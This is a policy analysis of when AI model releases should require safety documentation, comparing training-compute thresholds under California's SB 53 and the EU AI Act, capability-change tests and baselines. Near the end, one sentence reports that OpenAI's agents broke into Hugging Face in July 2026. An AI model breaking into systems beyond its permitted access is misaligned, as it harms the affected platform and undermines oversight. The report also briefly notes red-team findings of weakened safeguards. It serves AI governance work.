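# Criteria for deciding which AI model releases need safety documentation

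## What has to be decided, and what makes a test usable

In April 2025, OpenAI released the language model GPT-4.1 without a safety report. The news site CyberScoop noted that OpenAI's earlier fine-tuned models had come with such reports. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need one because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models.

AI developers release new models, smaller variants and updates many times a year. They publish a document with some of these releases, describing what the model can do, how they tested it for danger and what safeguards surround it. A documentation trigger is a rule for which releases must include this document. Some triggers are set by law. California, New York and Illinois have enacted transparency statutes for the most advanced models, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these statutes. Other triggers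 are developers' own policies or proposals from researchers. A trigger may depend on the computing power used in training, a rise in ability, new kinds of input or new tools, the number of users, or whether a change legally counts as a substantial modification.

### From training to release

A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers that determine how a program turns the text it receives into the text it produces. A developer sets these weights in stages. First, in pretraining, the program works through an enormous body of text, repeatedly guessing what comes next, and the training procedure shifts the weights a little after each guess. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers and uses reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts and strengthens whatever led to high scores. Refusals of dangerous requests come largely from this later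 stage, which can also produce large gains in skill. In its system card for the models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI describes large-scale reinforcement learning on the reasoning that these models write before they answer.

Most people use a model only through a product that the developer builds around its weights. The developer writes a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words), connects tools such as web search, adds filters that block certain requests or answers, and may install a router that picks one of several models for each question. Replacing any of these parts is a component change. The weights stay the same, but a model that could only describe a computer intrusion may be able to carry one out with the right tools.

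A model is released when people outside the developer can use it. Release takes several forms, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, gives an example of each. The research group EleutherAI released its Pythia models fully in the open. Meta lets people download the weights of Llama 3.3. OpenAI offered GPT-4 through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model that stays on OpenAI's machines. Google kept Gopher closed. The form matters for timing because a developer can repair or withdraw a model behind an API but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

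A single release can include several models and reach users in stages. GPT-4.1 came out as three models of different sizes on the same day, at first only for API customers, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *GPT-4.1* (2025). OpenAI later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in response to demand, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. Anyone drafting a trigger has to specify whether three sizes make one release or three, and whether a second, wider launch of the same weights counts again. Models that a company uses only internally fall outside any trigger tied to release. California handles these models separately under SB 53, its frontier AI law. A California Legislature analysis of the law describes assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, due every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

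A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the developer's published report on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini, a typical example, covers the data and training, the safety tests, and the results under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe dangers. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the Preparedness results and determined that neither model reached the "High" threshold in any of three tracked areas: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

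An addendum is a short supplement to an earlier card that covers only what has changed. OpenAI issued one for the two versions of GPT-5.1, Instant and Thinking, with new results from its standard safety tests. Even a short addendum can cover new risks, since OpenAI had by then expanded those tests to include conversations with users who may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania, and answers that encourage an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. Because addenda exist, a trigger has three possible outcomes (a full card, an addendum or nothing), and much of the argument over disputed releases would be easier if people said which one they wanted.

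### The class question and the change question

Disputes over a missing report tend to mix two questions. The class question is whether a model is the kind that needs documentation at all. The change question is whether it differs enough from the last documented model to need its own.

OpenAI's defence of GPT-4.1 answered the class question, but some of the evidence against the company concerned change. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a firm that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, found the model three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. The defence and this finding could both be true, because a model can be well behind the frontier and still behave less safely than the one it replaces.

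SB 53 combines both questions by requiring a transparency report for a new frontier model and for a substantially modified version of one. Under a rule like this, the developer first decides whether the model is in the covered class. A model outside the class needs no report, however large the change. For a model in the class, the developer must decide with every update whether the change is large enough to require a new report.

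*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that any law that treats frontier models differently from other AI systems must first define the term, which has at least two meanings. In ordinary use it covers the models among the most capable at the time, while in California law it covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A very capable model may fall below the legal threshold, and an old, inefficient one may exceed it, so a developer's claim that a model "is not frontier" is ambiguous unless the developer specifies which meaning it intends. *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* raises a similar problem with the term "artificial intelligence." It argues that existing definitions of AI fail the most important requirements for a legal definition, and that lawmakers would do better to name the specific risks they want to reduce.

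*The California Report* sorts the properties a rule can use into four groups: the developer (such as its headcount), cost (chiefly training compute), the model (such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities) and impact (such as how many commercial users depend on the model). The working group advises starting from the rule's purpose. Headcount or revenue may serve if lawmakers want to spare start-ups, but if they worry about misuse of a dangerous skill, they should look at tests of that skill. Safety documentation exists so that outsiders can judge a model's dangers and safeguards. By the working group's principle, that purpose points towards capability and impact, with compute as a stand-in that people choose because it is easy to count.

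A 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment proposes applying frontier rules to companies, based on something like their annual spending on AI research or computing, and giving the properties of individual models a smaller role. The working group cautions against thresholds based on the developer. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small entity can build a hugely influential model, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are small by headcount, and a size test may catch giant firms from other industries that are only trying AI out. The two positions are closer than they look, because the working group objects to generic measures of business size, and spending on AI research is not one of those.

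For documentation, though, a company-level trigger would make only the class question easy. It wouldn't help with the change question, because a company that spends billions on AI also ships minor updates, and someone still has to decide which of them need a document.

### Compared with what?

The change question can't be answered until someone names a baseline, the earlier model to compare the new one against. (OpenAI's addenda use "baseline" to mean a standard set of safety tests.) The three main candidates are the developer's previous release, its last documented release, and the best model on the market from any developer.

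Suppose a rule requires a report whenever a model gains ten points on some scale of ability. A developer documents a model that scores 100, then releases four updates that score 104, 108, 112 and 116. If the baseline is the previous release, each update gains four points and none needs a report, although by the end people are using a model that scores 16 points higher than the one in the system card. If the baseline is the last documented release, the third update is 12 points higher, so it needs a report and becomes the new baseline. If the baseline is the best model already on the market, and a rival sells one that scores 120, none of the developer's releases needs a report.

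If each release is compared with the previous one, ten updates that each fall just short of the threshold can add up to a gain of nearly ten times the threshold with no documentation. This can happen without the developer intending it, because frequent small releases are a normal way to make software. Comparing each release with the last documented one keeps the undocumented gain below the threshold, however many updates the developer ships.

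The "previous release" can also be hard to identify. eWeek reported that, in OpenAI's own testing, GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. But OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 between the two. Willison noted that GPT-4.1 scored higher than both on coding, so the choice of earlier model changes the size of the gain in this case but not its direction. With other models, it could change both.

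A market baseline, by contrast, measures whether a release adds a danger that people could not already get elsewhere. Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI came close to this idea in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), their comments on that draft. They suggested that a law might limit future extensions of its scope to models that are the most advanced to date in at least one domain, or that materially and substantially increase the risk of a named harm. They meant this as a limit on regulators, not as a test for single releases. A test for releases would have to rely heavily on the second criterion, because a model that trails the market may have weaker safeguards than the leader or reach people whom the leader does not. The legislature's findings in SB 53 include a related warning that models behind the frontier may pose significant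 catastrophic risk in the future (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

For most purposes, the last documented release is the best of the three baselines because it is the only one that ties the decision to what the public has read. It works for safety behaviour as well as ability. If a new version refuses fewer dangerous requests than the system card reports, the card is out of date, regardless of what competitors have released.

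### Standards for judging a test

California law lists some of the qualities that make such a test usable. Section 22757.14 of the state's Business and Professions Code, added by SB 53, directs the Department of Technology to review three definitions every year: "frontier model", "frontier developer" (a person who has trained such a model or begun to) and "large frontier developer" (one that, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the preceding year). The text, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, lists five things for the Department to consider. One is input from stakeholders, a matter of procedure. The other four describe a good definition: people can apply it early, it is simple to apply, outsiders can verify the answer, and it fits with other law. The first three of these four closely match considerations that *The California Report* had set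 out a few months before the law passed.

All of this concerns the class question. The statute does not schedule a review of California's answer to the change question, because "substantially modified" is not among the three definitions scheduled for review. The same considerations apply to the change question reasonably well, with some adjustment.

The Department must consider how far a person can tell, before starting to train or deploy a model, whether a definition will apply. *The California Report* explains that a developer can estimate training compute while drawing up a budget, but can measure capability only once the model exists and observe its effects only after launch. For safety documentation, the launch date matters most, because a developer who learns two months beforehand that a card is due can still run safety tests and act on the results. If the developer finds out only from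 user figures, people are already using the model and the developer can only describe it.

A test's simplicity depends partly on how hard the quantity is to measure and partly on whether people agree on how to measure it. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Justin Curl, 2025) describes a company that fine-tunes Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese firm Alibaba. California counts the computing used for the original training as well as the fine-tuning, but Alibaba did not disclose how much it used, so neither the company doing the fine-tuning nor a regulator can calculate the total. With the change question, the problem is more often disagreement about the method. Two engineers may both accept "a large gain in capability" as the test but disagree about which capability to measure, which benchmark to use, and how much time to give the model to think.

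Developers usually apply the test to themselves, so outsiders need a way to check the result. The working group cites an earlier AI rule in New York, under which the regulated parties decided for themselves whether they were covered. The group warns of what researchers there called null compliance, where a company publishes nothing and outsiders cannot tell whether it is breaking the rule or was never covered by it. A missing system card is ambiguous in the same way, and tests differ in how much of that ambiguity they remove. Outsiders can rerun an evaluation if they have access to the model. To check training compute, they may need access to machine records, and the size of the training data may be impossible to observe.

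Fit with other law matters partly because of cost, since a developer that sells in several places would rather determine only once whether a model is covered. California's statute directs the Department to align with any federal definition so far as that is consistent with the purposes of the state's law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that frontier AI frameworks agree more on what developers must do than on which developers and models the rules cover. For instance, the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk at a tenth of California's compute threshold, so a model between the two thresholds falls in the EU's class but not California's.

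Resistance to gaming is missing from the statute's list. Arnold and Bernardo had urged the working group to add it, along with three other qualities: how closely a measure tracks risk, how clearly a company can predict the answer, and how well the measure holds up over time. A developer could keep a model out of the class by training a large model and using it to teach a smaller one with similar abilities and far less recorded computing, as Curl describes. It could avoid a finding of change by splitting one big update into several small ones or picking a favorable baseline. Outsiders will rarely be able to prove that the developer meant to avoid the requirement, since smaller models are cheaper to run and small updates are easier to test. A good test therefore gives the same answer whatever the developer's motive.

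The last standard is how serious a rule's mistakes are. A rule can let a risky release go undocumented, or it can require a long report on a trivial one. Curl's examples show that California's class definition might do either, depending on how officials read it. If they count all the computing behind a model, Airbnb might qualify as a frontier developer for fine-tuning Qwen to handle customer service. If they count only a company's own share, firms such as Cursor and Harvey could deploy models at or near the frontier with little oversight. A measure that tracks risk poorly will lead to both kinds of mistake, and one that nobody updates will lead to more of them each year.

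The two errors have different consequences. When a risky release goes undocumented, customers build on it without knowing where its safeguards fail, and outside testers such as SplxAI have to find out after release. Surplus documentation takes up the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The working group considers the burden of disclosure modest because companies already produce much of the information for internal use, though this is less true of minor updates, for which a developer may have run few tests, than of major models. Surplus documentation can also make it harder for readers to find what matters. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* raises the concern that reporting under SB 53 could become an administrative formality, and the working group, writing about incident reports, warns that overly broad criteria can bury important information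 among unimportant details.

An addendum is useful for doubtful updates because writing two pages wastes little effort if the update turns out to be harmless. If the only options are a full card or no documentation, each mistake has larger consequences, and developers have a stronger reason to argue for no documentation. Arnold and Bernardo recommend tiered requirements in general, and suggest that regulators can probably treat similar models as one where the rules would produce redundant paperwork.

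### California's review

The California Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and a new set is due every year after that. The department took comments through an online form and said it would review only those that arrived before June 1, 2026. Its privacy notice allows it to publish all comments under the senders' names. So far as public records show, neither the recommendations nor the comments had been published by early December 2026. In August, the state's register of agency reports (*Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*) listed the due date but no filing.

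The Department's recommendations will not take effect by themselves, so a threshold that no longer matches the frontier will stay in force until the legislature votes to change it. Curl writes that the Department can update the definition of a frontier model, but under the statute it can only recommend changes in a report to the legislature. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators replaced that power with the annual report as one of several changes to meet opponents' concerns. Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, and on that view the change weakened the bill significantly.

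*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out laws like SB 53, identifies the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. On November 18, 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency issued recommendations. Under these, as summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing through training, development and deployment. Depending on how lawmakers wrote such standards, the choice of which companies to cover could matter much less, but developers would still need a rule for deciding when an update calls for a new report.

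## Testing by training compute

California and the EU both use training compute to decide which models face their strictest rules. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and a developer can estimate it with simple arithmetic before training begins. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give detailed instructions for making the estimate. They don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on them.

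### Counting the operations

For most language models, a rule of thumb is good enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds 4.

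At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is 63% of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about 6% of California's threshold of 10^26.

The formula assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. For these, the count should include only the parameters active for a given token. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, counting all of them overstates its training compute tenfold.

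The other common method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, each chip's peak operations per second, and the share of that peak the chips achieved. The Commission gives the example of an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100. At a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and 50% utilisation, the total is about 10^23 operations. Training the 70-billion-parameter model above would take 10,000 newer chips about 18 days, if each has a peak of 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of it.

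The hardware method is useful to an auditor who has the machine records but doesn't know the model's design. But it can mislead, because recent chips can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts all operations equally, regardless of precision. Two runs with identical chip-hours can therefore differ about twofold in training compute.

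Fine-tuning uses the same formula as pretraining, with far fewer tokens. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of what pretraining took. Reinforcement learning needs an extra term because the model has to generate attempts before they can be scored. Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes the usual 6. If the model generates a trillion tokens of attempts and the developer trains it on half of them, generation takes 1.4 × 10^23 operations and training takes 2.1 × 10^23, for a total of 3.5 × 10^23, or 5.6% of the pretraining compute.

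Developers also use computing power for work that is not obviously training, so two developers counting in good faith can include different things. The Commission lists what belongs in the total for the systemic-risk threshold. California's definition, which the California Department of Technology reproduces on its website, is much shorter. It includes the computing power for the original training run and whatever the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" to an earlier model.

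| Use of computing power | EU count for systemic risk | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Included | Included |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including data later discarded | Included | Not mentioned |
| Training an earlier model whose weights the new one reuses | Included | Included, but unclear if another company trained the earlier model |
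| Training a separate reward model to score attempts | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model that teaches this one | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Research experiments that only taught the staff something | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests | Excluded | Not mentioned |

For models below the systemic-risk class, the Commission uses a narrower count that takes in only the operations that directly update the weights.

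The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, provided the developer documents its assumptions. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the EU's threshold. This error matters little for a model at a tenth of the threshold or ten times the threshold. A developer near the threshold that wants certainty should assume that the rule applies.

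### Fixed thresholds

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly capable model that others can adapt to many uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2025), it was the first US legislation to define covered frontier models by a minimum amount of computing power. An earlier version of the bill also covered foundation models below that threshold, and a committee analysis for the California Assembly (2025) lists their exclusion among the changes legislators made to answer opponents.

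The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which it defines as those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must estimate the total before the main pretraining run starts and notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which can be months before release. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep tracking the total until training ends.

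A developer can contest the presumption with evidence, such as benchmark results, that its model is not among the most advanced. The developer carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

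California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have set a separate threshold for fine-tuned models. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below that threshold, the original developer would have remained responsible. SB 1047 would also have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, a power that nobody has under SB 53.

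A fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning is easy to state, but it becomes a smaller share of the base model's training compute as models grow. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations is 30% of the compute for a base model trained with 10^26 operations, but only 3% for one trained with 10^27.

### Multiples of an earlier model

The EU avoids this by making the threshold relative. If a company modifies another company's general-purpose model using more than a third of the original training compute, it becomes the provider of a new model and must write documentation for it. The rule doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later training the Commission treats as part of the same model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 operations.

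Because the number of parameters is the same before and after, the comparison depends only on the number of training tokens. The modifier becomes a provider if it trains the whole model on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, which in this case means more than 5 trillion. An ordinary fine-tuning run on 10 billion tokens would have to be 500 times larger to reach that threshold. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the test and calls it primarily forward-looking.

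Someone who modifies a model often can't find out how much compute the original took to train. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 (a third of 10^25) for a model with systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 (a third of 10^23) for any other general-purpose model. The Commission generally regards a language model as general-purpose if its training compute is above 10^23.

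These fallback values are usually much stricter than the main rule. If the original developer keeps the size of its training data secret, a company modifying the 70-billion-parameter model reaches the threshold after about 80 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion, which can leave it with documentation to write that the main rule wouldn't require. The company is better off trying the rule of thumb first, since a rough but defensible estimate of the training tokens may raise its threshold many times over.

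Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling severe risks, instead used multiples of effective compute, which adjusts the raw count of operations for better training methods. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the operations, each operation counts double. The 2023 policy required new safety evaluations at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The October 2024 version kept the fourfold figure, but measured it in areas relevant to risk, and lengthened the interval to six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements.

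Suppose Anthropic had compared the 70-billion-parameter model with a successor that used twice the raw compute and a method 2.5 times as efficient. The successor's effective compute would be five times as high, so it would need an evaluation. Effective compute is a better guide to ability than raw compute. It was also designed to measure how much a model has changed from its predecessor, which a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations can't do.

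The efficiency multiplier has no single value, because many improvements help large training runs more than small ones (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In an example with invented numbers, a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A developer that measured the gain in a small experiment would find almost no improvement. If it measured at full scale, the same change would meet the fourfold trigger without any extra computing. Outsiders would have trouble checking either figure, because the evidence comes from the developer's own experiments.

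In 2026 Anthropic dropped the multiple. The third version of its policy provides for risk reports every three to six months. When the company deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must also publish a discussion of how the model changes the analysis. The schedule is easy to check, but Anthropic makes the capability judgement itself, without a numerical threshold in the policy.

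### When another company trained the base model

SB 53 is unclear about whether a company must have done all of the training itself to count as a frontier developer. The compute count for a frontier model includes "the original training run", with no stated requirement that the same company carried it out. But the statute defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the definition, which suggests that the company must have performed the 10^26 operations itself.

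Curl's examples of Airbnb and Cursor reflect this ambiguity, and either reading can give poor results. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and adds 10^22 of its own to make a customer-service assistant. If the original run counts towards its total, the company is a frontier developer even though it did less than 0.01% of the computing. Suppose instead that one company trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second adds 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.4 × 10^26. If only a company's own computing counts, neither company is a frontier developer, and nobody has to publish a transparency report for the finished model.

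The narrower reading fits the words "has used" better and spares thousands of small firms. But it misses the second case, which is becoming more plausible as reinforcement learning grows and good open-weight models become available. The EU's rule handles both cases sensibly. The customer-service firm uses far less than a third of the original compute. The second company's 5 × 10^25 is well over a third of 9 × 10^25, so it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. California's Department of Technology could recommend a similar rule that counts a base model's compute towards the size of the finished model but makes a modifier responsible only if its own share is large.

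### When a larger model teaches a smaller one

Curl describes keeping a model below the threshold by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a large one (the teacher). Suppose training the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations and training the student took 3 × 10^25. The teacher is a frontier model under California law. The student's training alone falls well short of 10^26 operations, but the combined total is 2.3 × 10^26.

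On the most natural reading of SB 53, the student is not a frontier model. It has its own weights, so its developer has not modified "a preceding foundation model", and the statute doesn't mention teachers. The European Commission explicitly excludes the teacher's training compute from the student's total. The student in this example still exceeds the EU's threshold, because its own 3 × 10^25 FLOP is three times that amount. A student trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would fall below the threshold, however large its teacher.

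The student model might not escape the compute test entirely, because the Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data. If a teacher with 500 billion active parameters writes 3 trillion tokens for the student, that adds 3 × 10^24 operations and brings the student's total to 1.1 × 10^25. Those operations would not count if the developer had published the tokens, since the Commission reasons that public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

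The student's starting point matters even more. Developers sometimes make a student by cutting parts out of the teacher and then training what is left. The Commission counts the compute used to train any weights that a new model reuses, so the teacher's 2 × 10^26 counts toward this student's total. California's clause on modifying a preceding model would probably lead to the same result. If the student starts from random weights instead, the teacher's training compute does not count. Two students of the same size and ability, taught by the same teacher, can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold because of an engineering choice that users would not notice.

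Adding the teacher's compute to every student's total would cover too many models. A tiny model that a frontier model had taught to sort email, for example, would count as a frontier model too. New York's legislature tried a compromise in the version of its RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025. A student of a frontier model counted as a frontier model if its own training cost more than $5 million, which excluded models like the email sorter. Another solution would be to test the abilities of any model distilled from a covered model and use the results to decide whether to cover it too. This would be more accurate but would lose the simplicity that made compute appealing as a criterion.

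### Anthropic's figures

Until December 2026, people debating the 10^26-operation threshold mostly had to guess how much compute leading models used. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan (2026) added in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms and considers training compute an insufficient indicator of a model's capabilities.

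If California's compute count matches Anthropic's, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under SB 53, and the law does not require transparency reports for their release. Anthropic may still publish system cards voluntarily. A single model above 10^26 operations would still make Anthropic a frontier developer, and its company-wide duties would continue.

Under the law's cumulative clause, the duty can also begin with a minor update rather than at launch. Suppose a leading model takes 8 × 10^25 operations to train, and successive updates to the same weights add 5 × 10^24 each. The launch needs no report, although it brought the largest jump in ability. The fifth update pushes the total past 10^26 and makes the model a frontier model, even if that update barely improved its abilities.

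It is not certain that Anthropic counts training compute the way the statute does. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run. That covers the items SB 53 names, but it leaves open how Anthropic treated private synthetic data and whether it included the compute of earlier versions when one model was built on another. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov suspects that some Claude Opus models were made by continuing the pretraining of earlier ones. If so, and if Anthropic counted only the new compute for each version, the statutory totals would be higher than Anthropic's.

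Differences like these are unlikely to bring the models above the threshold. Kaplan wrote that in many cases the models used considerably less than 10^26, and a model at 3 × 10^25 would still fall below that figure if a stricter count tripled its total. The disclosure is good evidence that a 10^26 threshold misses some of the most capable models on the market, though it doesn't settle the legal status of any particular model.

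McCandlish drew the same conclusion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish said that relying on the threshold had already left one serious incident outside regulation, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for arguing for a rule that would cover more of its own models, but it can't see its competitors' figures, so it can't really know who would be affected most.

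### Does compute still work as a first filter?

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the best-known defence of such thresholds, Heim and Koessler argue that training compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. They call it an imperfect proxy. They would use it to identify models that might be dangerous, so that regulators hear about them and someone evaluates them, but not to decide which safeguards a model needs. They also want regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures as the technology changes.

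Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too fast for compute thresholds to work well. Small recent models were already outperforming much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Hooker expected fixed thresholds to fail, and proposed thresholds that move with the distribution of new models, together with an index that combines several measures of risk. Venkat Somala, Anson Ho and Séb Krier addressed the same problem in *Three Challenges Facing Compute-Based AI Policies* (2025), when developers had begun to get large gains from reinforcement learning and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A count of training operations includes little of the compute used for reinforcement learning and none of the compute used to answer.

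Later evidence on capability has mostly supported the critics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and less than 3 × 10^24 in two. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic recommends, models with that ability would fall below it again in about 15 months. Compute used when a model runs is a further problem for the threshold. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows that letting agents use more of this compute changes how capable they appear and how hard a task they can solve. A model can therefore be more or less dangerous depending on how much the user is willing to pay, even though its training compute stays the same.

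A fixed threshold can also catch too many models while missing the ones that matter. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to handle many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. Anthropic's disclosure is a reason to lower it. There can be good reasons for both changes, because spending on computing is rising while the compute needed for any given ability is falling. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) also argues for a definition that changes over time, but no single threshold can both keep the number of qualifying models small and catch capable models trained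 with less compute.

One alternative is to tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning find that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the record would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep the number of covered models under control, but it would miss efficient models that trail the record by more than a factor of ten. Developers would also need to know the size of their competitors' training runs, which most companies keep secret.

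Heim and Koessler's point that training compute can be estimated in advance has held up much better. Developers still have to reserve chips before a large run, and the EU's two-week notification duty works only because they can predict the total. No test of ability can be run on a model before it is trained. The prediction is less reliable when a developer keeps training a model after release, but the developer still knows the running total.

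Training compute has been harder to verify in practice than in theory. Nesov, who makes detailed estimates of AI training runs from hardware and prices, had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations. After Anthropic's announcement, Nesov concluded that several of them had probably used less than a third of that. If a careful outsider can be wrong by a factor of three, outsiders can't tell whether a model is above or below 10^26 without the developer's help. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job on their chips, with the hours, the model and the data, for auditors to check. They argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat a basic version, but that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. They want to measure how companies divide their computing between research and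 other work, but the same logs, which no law yet requires, would also let an auditor add up the compute behind a single model.

Training compute is also a poor guide to which updates need safety documentation. The reinforcement learning run in the example above took 5.6% as many operations as pretraining, about a sixth of what the EU's one-third rule would require, yet such runs can turn a model that answers questions into one that carries out long tasks on its own. Fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals of dangerous requests can take far less compute. A developer that used a compute multiple to decide which updates need an addendum would almost never write one.

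High training compute should still be a reason to require documentation. A run above 10^25 operations is expensive and takes planning, so a safety report adds comparatively little to the developer's costs, and the developer will know about the duty months ahead. But it is a mistake to exempt a model just because its count is low. The EU partly avoids this mistake because the Commission can designate a capable model that falls below its threshold. California has no such power, so a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations stays outside SB 53's definition, whatever it can do, until the legislature changes the law.

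## Testing by change in capability

A rule based on change in capability can catch efficient models that a compute threshold misses. Under this rule, a release needs safety documentation if its capability delta, the measured difference in ability between the release and its baseline, exceeds a set amount. Developers learn whether a release needs documentation later than they would with a compute threshold, but they will still know before launch if they don't leave the comparison to the last week.

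### Taking the measurement

Before it has any results, the developer should choose benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Updates often improve scores on some benchmarks but not others, so a developer that chooses afterwards can often support whichever conclusion it likes. The developer also needs a baseline, and the last documented release is usually the right one.

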